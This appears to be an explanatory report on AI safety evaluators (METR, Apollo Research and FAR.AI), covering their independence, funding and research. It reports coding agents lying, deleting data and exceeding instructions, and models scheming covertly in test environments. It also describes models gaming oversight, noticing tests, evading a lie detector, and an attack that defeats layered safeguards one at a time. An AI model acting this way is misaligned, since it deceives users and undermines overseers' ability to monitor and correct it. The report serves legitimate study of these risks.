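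Anthropic had even more power over the October review that Barnes co-wrote, since it could veto publication or redact any part, but it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not alter their conclusions. They had taken on the work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

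METR published its own approach to such assessments on 14 October 2026. Under the terms it used for the November studies, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration of research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

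The new terms prevent a company from secretly suppressing a bad finding, which is a clear improvement on a veto. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair, because publishing methods that speed up AI research would worsen the problem METR is trying to measure. An evaluator also has to keep such information safe. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

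Limited access was the main constraint on METR's work at OpenAI. METR said its report noted every redaction by OpenAI that was important to its conclusions about the Hugging Face incident. But in a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the company dictated the terms, allowed data from only one week and limited other access. Blumenthal's office also wrote that researchers later found nearly 20,000 more posts, which it took as a sign that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged.

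METR had asked for much more in July. It wanted outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder. It also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. In six days at OpenAI, investigators could learn a good deal about what the agents did, but they would need the access and experiments METR had proposed to find out why.

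Critics have also objected to personal ties and singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano is also a former member of METR's board, where Adam Gleave of FAR.AI currently sits.

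According to Curi, METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the investigation had ended. The timing is a reasonable defence of the August report, but it won't apply to future work on OpenAI. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in each assessment. For OpenAI, that would mean keeping the investigator concerned off the work or disclosing the marriage in the report.

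## Apollo Research and FAR.AI: Hobbhahn and Gleave

### Hobbhahn and Apollo's first three years

Unlike METR, which refuses money from AI companies, Apollo Research charges them for its work. Marius Hobbhahn has led Apollo since it started in London in 2023 with a team of eight. He grew up in Nuremberg and did a doctorate at the Max Planck research school in Tübingen in Bayesian machine learning, which uses probability to represent uncertainty. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, he was then a research fellow at Epoch, which forecasts AI trends.

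In autumn 2023 Hobbhahn told Prospect, a British magazine, that Apollo was investing in both interpretability research and testing how models behave. He compared the testing to psychology because the researcher has to infer what is going on inside the model from what it does.

By May 2026 Apollo's work had changed a good deal. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes three areas: scheming, monitoring and governance. The first priority in the scheming research was now a "science of scheming", the study of how changes in training affect the chance that a model will scheme. Evaluations had become the second priority, because researchers cannot use tests of today's models to predict what the next generation will do.

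Hobbhahn's job seems to have changed too. An undated MATS biography describes him as leading the evaluations team as well as the organisation. Apollo Research now lists him under monitoring and product, and Alexander Meinke heads research. Hobbhahn is the only one of the four senior leaders with "co-founder" in his title. Charlotte Stix, who runs governance, led the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Apollo had three people in a new San Francisco office in May and wanted more than ten there by the end of the year. It also planned to open a Washington office in June.

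### From a charity's project to a company

Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. It said it did so mainly because it expected more demand for its research and evaluations than a nonprofit could easily serve, and because it thought safety research and tools were so far behind that catching up would take a much larger organisation. It also predicted that frontier AI safety would become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. Apollo had raised the possibility of the change publicly in 2023 and had told its charitable funders about it.

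The original nonprofit owned the research that donors had paid for, so the new company had to buy it. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and paid the nonprofit the assessed price, which the announcement does not give. In January, Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but said the remaining money would go towards the nonprofit's mission, for example by building up the field of evaluations or studying scheming.

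The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not accept all the money it was offered. If the board grows from three seats to six, Apollo will reserve a second seat for an independent "mission director", so these directors would still hold only a third of the seats.

### Watcher

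The investors' money is meant to fund products, starting with Watcher, which Apollo introduced on 17 February 2026 with the networking company Tailscale. Apollo reported in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) that it had seen coding agents lie to their users, delete data and go far beyond their instructions. A person can check one agent's work, but cannot read every line of code or approve every action when a company runs hundreds of agents.

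Watcher has two parts. Watcher Live checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block an action or steer the agent back to its task. Watcher Analyze lets a security team review current and past sessions to find out what went wrong. Apollo compares the product to the software companies use to manage staff laptops and detect attacks on them. Like a laptop, an agent has access to company systems but isn't fully trusted.

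According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, the monitor catches 93% of severe failures, wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. These are Apollo's own figures for its own product, and they are a poor guide to how well Watcher would do against a capable model deliberately trying to evade it, the threat Apollo was founded to address.

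Companies use Watcher to monitor trillions of tokens (fragments of text that models read and write) each month, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. Apollo hopes problems in real use will help it build better monitors, and it intends to publish what it learns so that frontier developers can improve theirs.

### Evaluating its own customers

A developer that dislikes Apollo's findings can hire another evaluator next time or stop buying Watcher. The risk of losing a customer could lead Apollo to choose an easier test or describe a failure more gently, even if it never falsified a result.

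Apollo set out its position in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), two months before it became a company. It thinks developers should pay evaluators a fair market price, as clients do in more established industries. It refuses work where payment depends on the result, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also does not let staff evaluate a developer in which they have a financial interest.

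These rules deal well with the crudest conflicts of interest, since they would stop OpenAI from buying a stake in Apollo or paying extra for a favourable report. But Apollo still has an interest in being hired again. The rules also predate Watcher and do not mention product sales, although Apollo published only part of its internal policy. METR's ban on company money is stricter.

Apollo's record is somewhat reassuring. It published its first evidence of scheming after testing OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI kept working with Apollo. But Apollo was still part of a charity then and had no investors expecting a return.

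Selling Watcher could also tempt Apollo to be too harsh. In September 2026 Apollo attacked Codex auto-review, a system for monitoring OpenAI's coding agent, to look for weaknesses. It found some and is helping OpenAI fix them, according to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*. Watcher also works with Codex, so Apollo was testing something close to a competitor. Apollo now plans to do less of this outside testing and to work mainly through embedded evaluations, in which its staff have the same access as a developer's employees.

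### Why Hobbhahn worries most about scheming

Hobbhahn appears not to have published an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The Prospect profile mentions an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for humanity.

Hobbhahn testified on 30 September 2026 at the same Senate hearing as Chris Painter of METR. He said that highly capable, misaligned agents could hide their goals and actions to avoid being caught or shut down. LaCasse quotes him calling such agents "competent schemers" in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) compares a scheming model to an insider threat, because it appears to help while working against its users.

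Scheming differs from most other faults because it makes test results unreliable. More medical tests will reveal that a model is bad at medicine, but a scheming model may pass every test, as Christiano also warns.

In its May update, Apollo explains why this could get worse. Developers increasingly train models with reinforcement learning on long tasks, which may reward subtle deception, rule-breaking and gathering resources because these can help a model finish. More capable models are also better at recognising when they are being tested. With enough training, they may learn to satisfy whoever is checking them without becoming better aligned, which Apollo calls "oversight gaming".

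An experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI shows the difficulty. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni et al. (2025) trained two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against covert behaviour before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments where the models could secretly break rules or hide information. The o3 model did so 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% of the time afterwards.

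That is roughly a thirtyfold improvement. But the trained models were also more likely to notice that they were in a test, and models behaved better when they noticed, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. The 13% comes from environments that the researchers designed to encourage deception, so it does not measure how often o3 deceived ordinary users.

This experiment leaves a gap in Hobbhahn's argument, because "scheming" covers both an agent that hides how it cheated on a test and one that hides a plan to gain power. There is now strong evidence of the first kind, including from the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The second kind would require a model with ambitious goals that last beyond its current task, and Christiano, for one, thinks today's models do not work that way. Apollo expects future models to be much harder to align, but in May it was still studying whether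 training on long tasks makes misalignment worse as models grow.

### Automated research and the four requests to Congress

Hobbhahn told the senators that frontier developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, or by about autumn 2028. He was forecasting a capability and did not give a date for a catastrophe. He also said capabilities were advancing faster than the tools for monitoring and controlling them.

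His post on the hearing gives some examples. Anthropic's Claude could make the code for training a small model run 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The speedup is on a task where a computer can check the answer, and METR found in November that models do far better at such tasks than at open-ended research. The 26% figure is more relevant to his forecast because it covers work the company actually does.

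Automation would make scheming more dangerous because the models would be helping to build and test their successors. A scheming model could do poor safety research on purpose, or train the next model to share its goals, and fewer people would be reading the work. Apollo said in May that it would spend much of the rest of 2026 on what it calls "AI Handoff", when people hand significant decisions over to AI systems.

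Hobbhahn asked Congress to require developers to accept embedded evaluations by qualified independent researchers throughout development. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) adds that he wanted these evaluations to cover the companies' internal use of models too. He also asked for better monitoring and control, for models to keep reasoning in a form people can read, and for a science of AI training that can predict dangerous behaviour, as other branches of engineering can predict failures.

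The request for readable reasoning may already be late. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form humans could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," according to Liu. The year before, researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, which they could not fully understand. Another model might learn to translate such reasoning, but Hobbhahn called that "a very brittle solution", presumably because people would have to trust the translator.

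Apollo sells evaluations and monitoring, so it would gain commercially if Congress required them. That is a stronger reason to scrutinize the details, such as who decides which evaluators are qualified, than to reject the idea, because METR takes no money from developers and has asked for similar access. Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots" and told the senators that people might not be so lucky next time.

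### FAR.AI under Gleave and Berzins

Adam Gleave did his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, who has long argued that AI systems should be uncertain about what people want. He worked at Google DeepMind with the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving. His early research covered how machines can learn people's values and how reliable they are under attack. More recently he has worked on finding and removing deception in frontier models, according to his FAR.AI profile.

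Karl Berzins is FAR.AI's co-founder and president. He was at first its chief operating officer, a post Boston Nyer now holds. By July 2026, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI* listed 43 staff, 20 of them technical, including head of engineering Jenn Thom.

FAR.AI, which has called itself an "AI security research and adoption non-profit", spends much of its time breaking AI systems. In one of its best-known experiments, from 2023, researchers beat a superhuman Go program by tricking it into serious blunders, without being better at Go. They later tried three defences, which stopped the known attacks, but the researchers then found new ones that worked.

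"Adoption" means getting developers and governments to use the results, which FAR.AI encourages partly by publishing comparisons of models. In February 2026 it reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro would attempt almost any harmful persuasion it was asked for, while newer OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never complied on the most extreme topics. Such a comparison gives the worst performer a reason to improve. FAR.AI does not emphasize adoption everywhere, though. In autumn 2026 its home page, *Frontier Alignment Research*, used the phrase "research & education non-profit".

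### Gleave's cautious optimism

Like Hobbhahn, Gleave appears not to have published a probability of catastrophe. In a September 2025 interview, he described a "cautiously optimistic" view of life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do (The Cognitive Revolution, *Full-Stack AI Safety*, 2025). He discussed the timing of three tiers of AI capability separately.

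Gleave expected that people might go through "gradual disempowerment", keeping a good standard of living but having less control relative to AI systems. Other researchers usually use this phrase as a warning. People could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over work in companies and governments, without a sudden takeover, and could end up unable to get it back. Gleave's version is more comfortable, but it still depends on AI systems continuing to treat people well after people have lost much of their power to insist on it.

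He also suggested that AI systems might come to matter morally in their own right, and criticised "carbon chauvinism", the view that only biological minds count. If he is right, a future with less human control could still contain much of value. But this would not reassure anyone who doubts that AI systems can have experiences, or who thinks humans should keep control of their future even if they would be comfortable without it.

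FAR.AI also studies nearer dangers. In July 2025 it found that fine-tuning, the extra training that some developers let customers do, could make leading models give detailed help with serious crimes. It advised treating the release of any model that people can fine-tune as also releasing its "evil twin", with the same abilities and no safeguards. In a December 2025 talk, Gleave said that concrete harms, including AI-assisted crime and deception by models, had become easier to see that year.

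### Several imperfect safeguards

Gleave is optimistic partly because of "defence in depth", the idea that several imperfect safeguards can together be good enough. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters for users' questions and the model's answers. Gleave's research on Go suggests why he would not rely on a single perfect safeguard.

If three safeguards each miss one dangerous request in ten, and they fail for unrelated reasons, only one request in 1,000 would get past all three. But an attacker who could tell which safeguard had stopped each attempt could defeat them one at a time, in about 30 tries (ten for each safeguard) instead of about 1,000.

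FAR.AI found a weakness of this kind less than three months before the interview. It tested layered safeguards with an attack that targeted them one by one. The attack succeeded 71% of the time in scenarios involving catastrophic risks, where conventional attacks had never succeeded.

Gleave co-authored that research, so he knew about the problem when he defended the approach. His defense is consistent with the findings, because the layers did stop every conventional attack, and developers can make the newer kind harder by not revealing which layer refused a request. But the result shows that multiplying the layers' failure rates together doesn't give a reliable estimate of the overall failure rate.

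The experiment was about people misusing a model. A misaligned model could be harder to stop, because it might have inside information about the safeguards. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Senate in September 2026 that AI already writes almost all of the leading companies' code, which may well include code for their safeguards.

### Lie detectors and proof of safety

Gleave's more recent research has tried to catch deception during training. People who rate a model's answers sometimes prefer a deceptive one by mistake, which teaches the model to deceive. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski, Adam-Day and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector to flag suspicious answers for more careful, more expensive reviewers.

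The method worked better on larger models. Undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to 14% in one with 405 billion. This is encouraging for anyone who expects deception to get harder to catch as models grow, though 14% is still high. The method was less reliable when the detector and the model were trained on different kinds of data. This is a serious limitation because nobody can collect examples of every lie a future model might tell.

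A model may also learn to beat the detector. In February 2026 Gleave and his colleagues reported that models trained against a detector sometimes changed their internal workings to avoid it, or added justifications that got a deceptive answer past it. The researchers could prevent both by combining a penalty for detected deception with a strong limit on how far training could change the model. In its May update, Apollo asked whether training against misaligned preferences will fail. This result suggests that it does not have to, at least in the coding tasks the researchers used.

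After a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, FAR.AI concluded that capability would keep advancing on its own and that reliability needed more attention, by which it meant making systems safe and being able to prove it. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that the field still has far to go, since some evaluations use only a fraction of the computing power a model has in real use, and on some benchmarks the models are now better than the experts who grade them.

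Gleave mostly wants to develop technical measures that give governments more choices. He rejects the idea that they must either hold back innovation or leave AI unregulated. In March 2025, he and his colleagues asked companies to report two sets of tests, one of what a model can do before they add safeguards and one of whether the safeguards work. A company that publishes only the second set may hide how much depends on those safeguards. In the September interview, he said FAR.AI had the skills and structure to act as a private regulator, though this was not its main plan. In that role, it would regulate companies that it also advises.
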